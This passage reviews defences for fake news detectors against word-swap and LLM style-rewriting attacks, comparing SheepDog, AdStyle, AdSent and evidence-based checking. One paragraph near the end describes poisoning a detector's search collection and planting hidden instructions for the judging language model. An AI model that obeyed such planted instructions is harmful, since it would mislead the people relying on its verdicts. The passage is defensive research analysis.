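Recent work extends smoothing to large language models. *CluCERT* (2025) masks random words and replaces them with similar ones before taking the vote. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) randomly replaces or masks parts of the text, as is done when training a diffusion model to restore damaged text, and certifies a label if its probability can't fall below one half. If these methods needed as many draws as SAFER, certifying one post would take thousands of calls to a large model.

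Other researchers still work on small networks. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) limits how steeply a network's output can change as its input changes. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also limit the curvature, or how quickly that slope changes, in LSTMs and convolutional networks. If the input vector changes by $\delta$, their bound on the change in an output $F$ is

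$$|F(x+\delta) - F(x)| \le \sum_j M_j|\delta_j| + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{jk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|,$$

where $M$ bounds the slope and $T$ the curvature.

The second sum doesn't seem to help the proof. Since $M$ bounds the slope at every allowed input, the first sum is normally enough, and adding the second only loosens the bound. Any benefit probably comes from training the network to be smoother.

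Bouri and colleagues report 90.7% certified accuracy on a Yahoo dataset, about 23.4% better than the slope-only method. A classifier's certified accuracy can't exceed its accuracy on unaltered text, and the best classifier in Wang and colleagues' tests got only 77.7% on Yahoo! Answers. The 90.7% figure may therefore come from an easier task or measure something else.

### Why the proof doesn't cover a rewritten article

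A certificate covers only the texts in $B(x)$. Each has as many words as the original, and the word at each position comes from that position's list. For "Officials quietly buried the shocking report", this excludes "The report was shocking, so officials made sure that nobody heard about it" and the original with "quietly" deleted. When a language model rewrites a whole article, almost every sentence breaks these constraints.

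Bouri and colleagues point out that many certified defences assume, often unrealistically, that the defender knows the attacker's synonym list. An attack that gets its substitutes from BERT can, with a single swap, introduce a word outside the list the defence assumes.

Enlarging the set to include rewrites would be difficult even with unlimited computing power, because someone would have to define which rewrites keep an article's claims, and no program can reliably check that. If the set included a version that made the false claim true, the certificate would guarantee a wrong answer on that version. This can already happen with word swaps, since many of the synonyms in these lists aren't synonyms in context.

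### Which protections carry over

Knowing the attack in advance helps less against synonyms and paraphrases than against simpler edits. In *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), a competition to detect machine-written text, the two winning teams caught 97.7% of the machine-written texts in a test with known attacks. But synonym and paraphrase attacks were still hard to defend against, even for teams that had the attack code. Simple preprocessing can remove added spaces but can't recover the wording that a paraphrase replaced.

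In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested whether training against one attack protects against others. They studied text-scoring models rather than fake news detectors: retrievers, which find passages for a search query; rerankers, which order those passages; and reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. An attacker typically tries to make an irrelevant passage or a bad answer score higher than a good one.

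The table shows two of the attacks. The first uses a masked language model to choose word swaps, much as BERT-ATTACK does. Its results are the average number of edits needed to succeed, with a failed attack counted as 512. None of the training methods used these swaps. The second attack inserts an unrelated sentence and succeeds if the score rises.

| Training | Rerankers: edits needed | Rerankers: insertion success | Reward models: edits needed | Reward models: insertion success |
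| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adversarial training | 87.6 | 21.1% | 48.6 | 2.33% |
| Typos and simple word edits | 115 | 23.0% | 71.4 | 1.79% |
| HotFlip swaps | 111 | 21.8% | 76.2 | 2.04% |
| PGD | 90.9 | 20.1% | 65.8 | 1.99% |
| Inserted text | 82.5 | 0.20% | 73.5 | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 87.5 | 21.1% | 61.3 | 2.23% |
| All except paraphrases | 116 | 0.32% | 83.1 | 0.03% |

Training on typos or HotFlip swaps made it harder for the new word swaps to succeed, but did little against inserted sentences. Training on insertions almost eliminated successful insertions and helped reward models, but not rerankers, resist word swaps. Combining these kinds of training gave the broadest protection, with little or no loss of performance on ordinary inputs.

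Despite these defences, word swaps still succeeded in more than 90% of cases against every model in the table when the attacker could make up to 512 edits. Tamber and colleagues chose such a large limit because a smaller one can make a model look more robust than it is.

Paraphrase training had weak and inconsistent effects, and it left rerankers slightly easier to attack with typos and HotFlip swaps. Tamber and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each training text and trained the scoring model to give both versions similar scores. They don't explain why this helped so little, but the choice of examples may be partly why. An ordinary paraphrase is fluent and doesn't target the model's weaknesses, while the attacks search for odd edits that exploit them. Paraphrase training also penalises a difference between the two scores whichever is higher, whereas the methods based on typos, HotFlip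 and inserted sentences specifically penalise a score that rises after an edit.

The tests included no paraphrase attack, so paraphrase training may still protect against paraphrases. For fake news, the closest equivalent to testing this is to train a detector on restyled articles and then attack it with restyled articles.

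## Training detectors to ignore style

Wu and colleagues ran this test on SheepDog, a detector they built to withstand their publisher attack. An ordinary fake news detector trains on real news that is mostly sober and fake news that is often sensational, so it learns to use tone as a clue. SheepDog trains on sober and sensational versions of every article, real or fake, so tone no longer helps it predict the label.

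### How SheepDog works

GPT-3.5 writes two new versions of each training article. One imitates a reliable source in a tone picked at random from "objective and professional" and "neutral". The other imitates an unreliable source in either an "emotionally triggering" or a "sensational" tone. The instructions don't name a publisher, so the detector doesn't train on the *National Enquirer* and CNN versions used in the attack.

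A RoBERTa model then classifies all three versions. Write $p$ for its probabilities of "real" and "fake" on the original article, $p_R$ for those on the reliable-style version and $p_F$ for those on the sensational one. The first loss penalises disagreement between them:

$$L_{\text{style}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_R) + \text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_F)\big), \qquad \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

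KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two predictions are the same and grows as they differ more. Suppose the model gives a fake article a 0.90 probability of being fake, but gives its sober version 0.30 and its sensational version 0.95. The two divergences are 0.79 and 0.02, which average to a loss of about 0.41, nearly all of it from the sober version. If training raises the sober version's probability to 0.85, the loss falls to about 0.02.

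A model could bring this loss to zero by predicting 50% for every article. The second loss, $L_{\text{news}}$, prevents that by comparing the prediction on the original article with the correct label (in the example, $-\ln 0.90 \approx 0.11$). Neither loss compares predictions on the rewrites with the correct label, so if the model gets an original wrong, the first loss trains it to make the same mistake on the rewrites.

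The third loss comes from a second task, predicting why an article is fake. GPT-3.5 receives each fake article and lists which of four problems it has: no credible sources, conflict with reputable sources, false or misleading information, or biased opinion. RoBERTa has to predict these four yes-or-no answers for the original and both rewrites. For real articles, all four answers are "no". The total loss is the plain sum

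$$L = L_{\text{style}} + L_{\text{news}} + L_{\text{attr}}.$$

These reasons are only partly about content, though Wu and colleagues describe them as focused on it. GPT-3.5 gives them without looking anything up, and "biased opinion" is at least partly a matter of style. The second task also largely repeats the real-or-fake question, since real articles always get a "no" for all four reasons.

### Results on the four attack sets

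The table gives F1 scores. Each attack column names the tabloid that GPT-3.5 imitated for real news, then the newspaper or broadcaster it imitated for fake news. "Best other" is the highest score among the 13 detectors in the original attack.

| Dataset | Detector | Unaltered | *Enquirer*, CNN | *Enquirer*, *NYT* | *Sun*, CNN | *Sun*, *NYT* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PolitiFact | RoBERTa | 87.40 | 76.17 | 74.95 | 78.28 | 77.05 |
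| PolitiFact | Best other | 87.76 | 77.60 | 75.57 | 80.60 | 80.35 |
| PolitiFact | SheepDog | 88.39 | 80.99 | 79.89 | 82.36 | 81.24 |
| GossipCop | RoBERTa | 74.05 | 71.00 | 70.47 | 72.56 | 72.02 |
| GossipCop | Best other | 75.36 | 71.60 | 71.15 | 73.74 | 73.10 |
| GossipCop | SheepDog | 75.75 | 74.45 | 74.38 | 75.95 | 75.88 |
| LUN | RoBERTa | 82.12 | 52.47 | 53.62 | 68.31 | 69.46 |
| LUN | Best other | 84.06 | 66.34 | 67.08 | 76.11 | 75.56 |
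| LUN | SheepDog | 93.04 | 85.63 | 86.06 | 87.89 | 88.32 |

SheepDog has the highest score in every column, without losing accuracy on unaltered articles. Under the first attack, it beats RoBERTa by 33 points on LUN but by only about 5 on PolitiFact, where the attack still lowers SheepDog's score by more than 7 points.

Almost all of the improvement comes from the rewrites. Without them, the scores in the first attack are 76.71, 70.98 and 53.27 on the three datasets, about the same as RoBERTa's. Without the second task, they are 80.73, 73.74 and 84.83, less than a point below the full system. Removing the rewrites also removes the style loss, so this comparison doesn't show whether the loss matters. Simply adding the rewrites to the training data with their original labels might have worked as well.

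Wu and colleagues also trained SheepDog with one fixed pair of tones at a time. They call the results stable, which is fair for PolitiFact and GossipCop, where scores for the four pairs were within 1.4 points of each other, but not for LUN. In the first attack on LUN, SheepDog scored 86.18 and 85.55 with the two pairs that included "sensational", and 77.42 and 76.77 with the two that used "emotionally triggering" instead. Of the four tones, "sensational" is probably the closest to a *National Enquirer* story, so even within this experiment, the protection depended on how well the training tones matched the attack.

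SheepDog could also have learned to recognise GPT-3.5's writing patterns, because GPT-3.5 wrote both the training rewrites and the attack. This was not a big problem. When LLaMA2 wrote the training rewrites instead, SheepDog scored 80.82, 74.04 and 81.87 against the same attack, and only the LUN score fell noticeably.

### Searching for the most confusing tones

Four fixed tones cover only a small part of what a language model can do to an article. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, worry that a detector may simply memorise them. Their method, AdStyle, looks for new rewriting instructions as training goes on, and picks the ones that the current detector handles worst. It runs for ten rounds:

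1. GPT-3.5 receives earlier instructions with a score for each, and writes 30 new ones that it expects to score lower.
2. AdStyle applies each new instruction to 30 random training articles and runs the detector on the results.
3. It selects three instructions that confuse the detector, keep the meaning and differ from one another.
4. It rewrites the whole training set with those three, and trains the detector on the originals and the rewrites with their original labels.

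The score uses AUC, the chance that the detector rates a random fake article as more likely to be fake than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. For an instruction $c$, the score is

$$s_c = |0.5 - \text{AUC}_c|,$$

so the best instructions are those that reduce the detector to guessing. Park and colleagues avoid instructions that push the AUC well below 0.5, on the grounds that rewrites which reverse the detector's judgement have probably damaged the content. With only 30 articles, half of them fake, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.1, so many of the differences that GPT-3.5 receives as feedback must be noise.

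The feedback still helped. Park and colleagues tested the detector on PolitiFact articles that GPT-3.5 had rewritten in the style of the same four publishers. The average AUC was 0.940 for full AdStyle, 0.930 when AdStyle picked three of the 30 instructions at random, and 0.883 when GPT-3.5 wrote the instructions without seeing any scores. SheepDog's average was 0.901, so its four fixed tones worked better than new ones invented without feedback.

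Here are the average AUCs under attack, with all the training data and with a tenth of it. Constraint is a dataset of social media posts about COVID-19.

| Training data | Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | Constraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | Ordinary | 0.611 | 0.692 | 0.819 |
| 10% | SheepDog | 0.653 | 0.750 | 0.893 |
| 10% | AdStyle | 0.783 | 0.813 | 0.922 |
| 100% | Ordinary | 0.855 | 0.845 | 0.874 |
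| 100% | SheepDog | 0.901 | 0.867 | 0.963 |
| 100% | AdStyle | 0.940 | 0.872 | 0.972 |

AdStyle is most useful when labelled articles are scarce. With the full training sets, its lead over SheepDog nearly disappears on the two larger datasets.

This is probably an easier test than Wu and colleagues' attack because each version of the test set apparently puts real and fake articles into the same publisher's style, while the original attack shifts their styles in opposite directions. It is also easier because AUC depends only on how the detector ranks the articles. If a tabloid style raises every article's fake score by the same amount, the AUC stays the same, even if hundreds of real articles are now classified as fake.

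The instructions AdStyle found are strange. One asks for a "nonsensical and absurdly exaggerated tone with a hint of horror", and another for a chaotic and disorganised one. A news report rewritten in the first tone seems unlikely to keep its facts. AdStyle checks meaning by asking GPT-3.5 whether the two versions match, and the final AUC fell by only about a point when Park and colleagues left that check out of the selection. The detector may therefore be learning that an absurdly exaggerated version of a true story is still real news.

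### Removing the tone instead

SheepDog and AdStyle show the detector many tones so that it learns to disregard them. AdSent, the defence that Tahmasebi and colleagues propose alongside their sentiment attack, tries to leave the detector with only one. LLaMA-3.1-8B rewrites every training article in a neutral tone, and a second copy of the model learns to label the neutral versions. When a new article arrives, AdSent neutralises it first and then classifies the result. (Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Cross-Modal Consistency for Fake News Detection in Short-Form Videos*, combine the two ideas by giving their detector a video's original text together with neutral, formal and sensational rewrites.)

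On neutralised test articles, AdSent did better than SheepDog and an ordinary DeBERTa detector:

| Detector | PolitiFact F1 | GossipCop F1 | Real GossipCop articles labelled real | Fake GossipCop articles labelled fake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 67.03 | 70.35 | 55% | 87% |
| SheepDog | 82.98 | 39.63 | 7% | 96% |
| AdSent | 87.76 | 78.33 | 89% | 72% |

The text of the paper gives AdSent's GossipCop score as 78.56 instead of 78.33. The precision and recall in the table give a score of about 78.3, so the lower figure is probably correct. That row contains another error, because it lists an accuracy of 79.41%, while its two recall figures imply 80.4% on a test set that is half real and half fake. Neither discrepancy is large enough to change the ranking.

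AdSent's lead on PolitiFact amounts to four of the 90 test articles. The test also favours AdSent because it trained on articles that the same model had neutralised in the same way.

On GossipCop, SheepDog labelled about 95% of the articles fake and scored 39.63, far below a DeBERTa model with no defence. Tahmasebi and colleagues conclude that robustness to style doesn't fully transfer to sentiment. But "neutral" is one of the four tones that SheepDog trains on, so this should have been one of its easier tests. Unfamiliarity with LLaMA's prose can't fully explain the result either, because LLaMA also wrote the sentiment attack on GossipCop, where SheepDog scored 70.64. A detector that gives almost every article the same label may have been trained or set up wrongly, so I would treat the 39.63 as unexplained until someone repeats the experiment.

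### Whether robustness carries over

The sentiment attack is a fairer test of SheepDog because its training didn't directly prepare it for positive or negative rewrites. SheepDog lost 11.5 points on PolitiFact and 6.4 on GossipCop, while ordinary RoBERTa lost 21.5 and 16.1. Training against one kind of restyling therefore reduced the loss from another by about half on PolitiFact and 60% on GossipCop.

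Tahmasebi and colleagues also tried the reverse and tested AdSent on PolitiFact under the four publisher attacks. It scored 85.47, 84.38, 87.74 and 86.64, 4.5 to 5.4 points above SheepDog, even though SheepDog was designed for this attack. They take this as a sign that sentiment training generalises to style.

It might, but the two detectors differ in more than their training. AdSent uses a model with 8 billion parameters, while SheepDog uses the much smaller base version of RoBERTa. Isolating the effect of training would require a comparison with the same LLaMA model trained on the original articles, which is missing. Wu and colleagues' results with LLaMA2-13B suggest that a large model isn't enough by itself. After training on original articles and rewrites together, it scored only 44.44 on PolitiFact under the first attack, though it was an older model trained with a single pass through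 the data.

The separate results for real and fake articles are more interesting than the averages. These are for PolitiFact, before and after the *National Enquirer* and CNN attack:

| Detector | Fake labelled fake, before | Fake labelled fake, after | Real labelled real, before | Real labelled real, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SheepDog | 88% | 82% | 91% | 80% |
| AdSent | 84% | 93% | 96% | 78% |

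AdSent caught more of the fake articles after GPT-3.5 had rewritten them in the style of CNN than before. Its entire drop in performance came from real articles rewritten in a tabloid style, as did two thirds of SheepDog's. On this small test set, disguising fake articles as CNN stories helped little against SheepDog and not at all against AdSent.

AdStyle remained robust to several attacks it hadn't been trained on. When Gemini-Pro rewrote PolitiFact articles, AdStyle's average AUC was 0.912, compared with 0.890 for SheepDog and 0.831 for an ordinary detector. AdStyle's AUC stayed above 0.94 when GPT-3.5 summarised the articles, and also when GPT-3.5 received each article's label and altered the article to make the detector misclassify it.

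Testing a detector on a different dataset lowers its score more than any of these attacks. When Tahmasebi and colleagues trained SheepDog on PolitiFact and tested it on LUN, it scored 66.34 on the unaltered articles and 59.67 on neutralised ones, compared with 93.04 when it was trained on LUN. They report that AdSent scored higher than SheepDog on both versions and that neutralising the articles lowered its score less. Both datasets are mostly about politics, but PolitiFact's labels come from fact-checkers and LUN's from the reputation of the source, so a detector that had learned PolitiFact's labels perfectly could still do badly on LUN.

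He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FACTGUARD*, consider it uncertain whether training on rewrites works against styles the detector wasn't trained on. The evidence above is somewhat more encouraging, but it comes from a few datasets and from attacks that mostly rewrite each article once. SheepDog and AdSent haven't been tested against an attacker who rewrites an article repeatedly, using the detector's outputs as a guide, which made attacks on other classifiers much more successful. Other kinds of news may also need their own defences. *Exposing Pink Slime Journalism* reports that edits by ordinary language models cut the F1 of detectors for "pink slime", deceptive articles that pass as local reporting, by up to 40%, and proposes a separate training method for these detectors.

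### What the rewriting costs

SheepDog needs two rewrites per training article, or about 12,700 for GossipCop, and none after training. AdStyle rewrites the whole training set three times in each of ten rounds, or roughly 190,000 rewrites for the same dataset, plus 9,000 to score the candidates. AdSent needs about 6,300 for training, but it also has to rewrite every article it classifies. On a platform that screens millions of posts, AdSent would soon need the most rewrites of the three.

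The rewrites also have to keep the facts. Wu and colleagues' automatic check covered only the objective versions, but sensational versions are more likely to contain additions, and SheepDog's loss trains the detector to give an article and its embellished version the same label. Checking a whole training set by hand would take too long. Tahmasebi and colleagues used LLaMA-3.1-8B to judge the 30 rewrites that their expert had checked. Its agreement with the expert was decent (Cohen's kappa of 0.66) but not good enough for it to replace a person.

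Training BERT to withstand synonym swaps made it more likely to miss antonym swaps. Similarly, a detector that has learned to give the same verdict on several versions of an article may also give the same verdict when a fact has changed. None of the three papers tests this. All their attacks change the style and are supposed to keep the facts, so a detector that recognised an article by its topic and the names in it would pass without responding to what the article claims.

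Discarding tone seems to reduce accuracy little, if at all, on these datasets, where SheepDog is at least as accurate as its rivals on unaltered articles. It would badly hurt propaganda detection. AdSent would probably delete "heartless" from the invented sentence about the mayor, and that word is the reason the sentence is labeled propaganda. Discarding tone would also be a poor choice for deciding which articles fact-checkers should look at first, because style works fairly well for that.

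### Checking the claims instead

FactGuard, a detector by He and colleagues, goes beyond removing tone by using a language model to reduce each article to its topic and main events. The language model also writes a separate comment on whether anything in the article conflicts with common sense. A smaller model then classifies the article using both, and another component adjusts how much weight the comment gets. The smaller model also receives the original article, so style can still influence the result. The language model's common sense comes from its training, which doesn't include the latest news.

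A detector that retrieves evidence can avoid that limit. It extracts the claims in an article, searches for documents about them, and classifies each claim as supported or refuted by those documents. The sober and the heartless versions of the sentence about the mayor both contain the claim that three hospitals will close, so a council document that lists only one closure refutes both. In principle, the verdict depends on the article's claims rather than its style.

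An attacker can target the evidence a detector uses. Wei and colleagues describe several ways to do this in their survey of language models and misinformation. An attacker can write pages that support a false claim, or plant documents in the collection the detector searches, worded so that a search for a particular claim will find them. Small changes to a planted document can raise its rank in the search results. A document can also contain hidden instructions to the language model that judges it. In a system that works through many steps on its own, an error caused by one of these attacks can affect every later step.

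Wording matters again at two points in this process. The search is usually based on the claim, so a paraphrase can bring up different documents, and a language model then has to compare the claim with those documents. The 2026 attack by Bethany and colleagues succeeded on 20% to 40% of claims against modern evidence-based systems, which suggests that sensitivity to wording is a weakness, although some of the rewrites may have changed the claim's meaning.

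Evidence may also not exist yet. If an article is the first report of an event, a search will find nothing that supports or refutes it, and the correct verdict is FEVER's third, "not enough information". A platform would still have to decide what to do with the post, and its only tool would be a detector that uses only the text.

Even so, I think checking claims against evidence is the better long-term defense against style attacks. Restyling an article takes one request to a language model, whereas planting documents that a search engine will rank highly usually takes more work. But SheepDog, AdStyle and AdSent have only been compared with other detectors that judge the text by itself. To measure how much retrieval helps, researchers could check which of Wu and colleagues' restyled articles still make their original claims, then run the articles through an evidence-based system.
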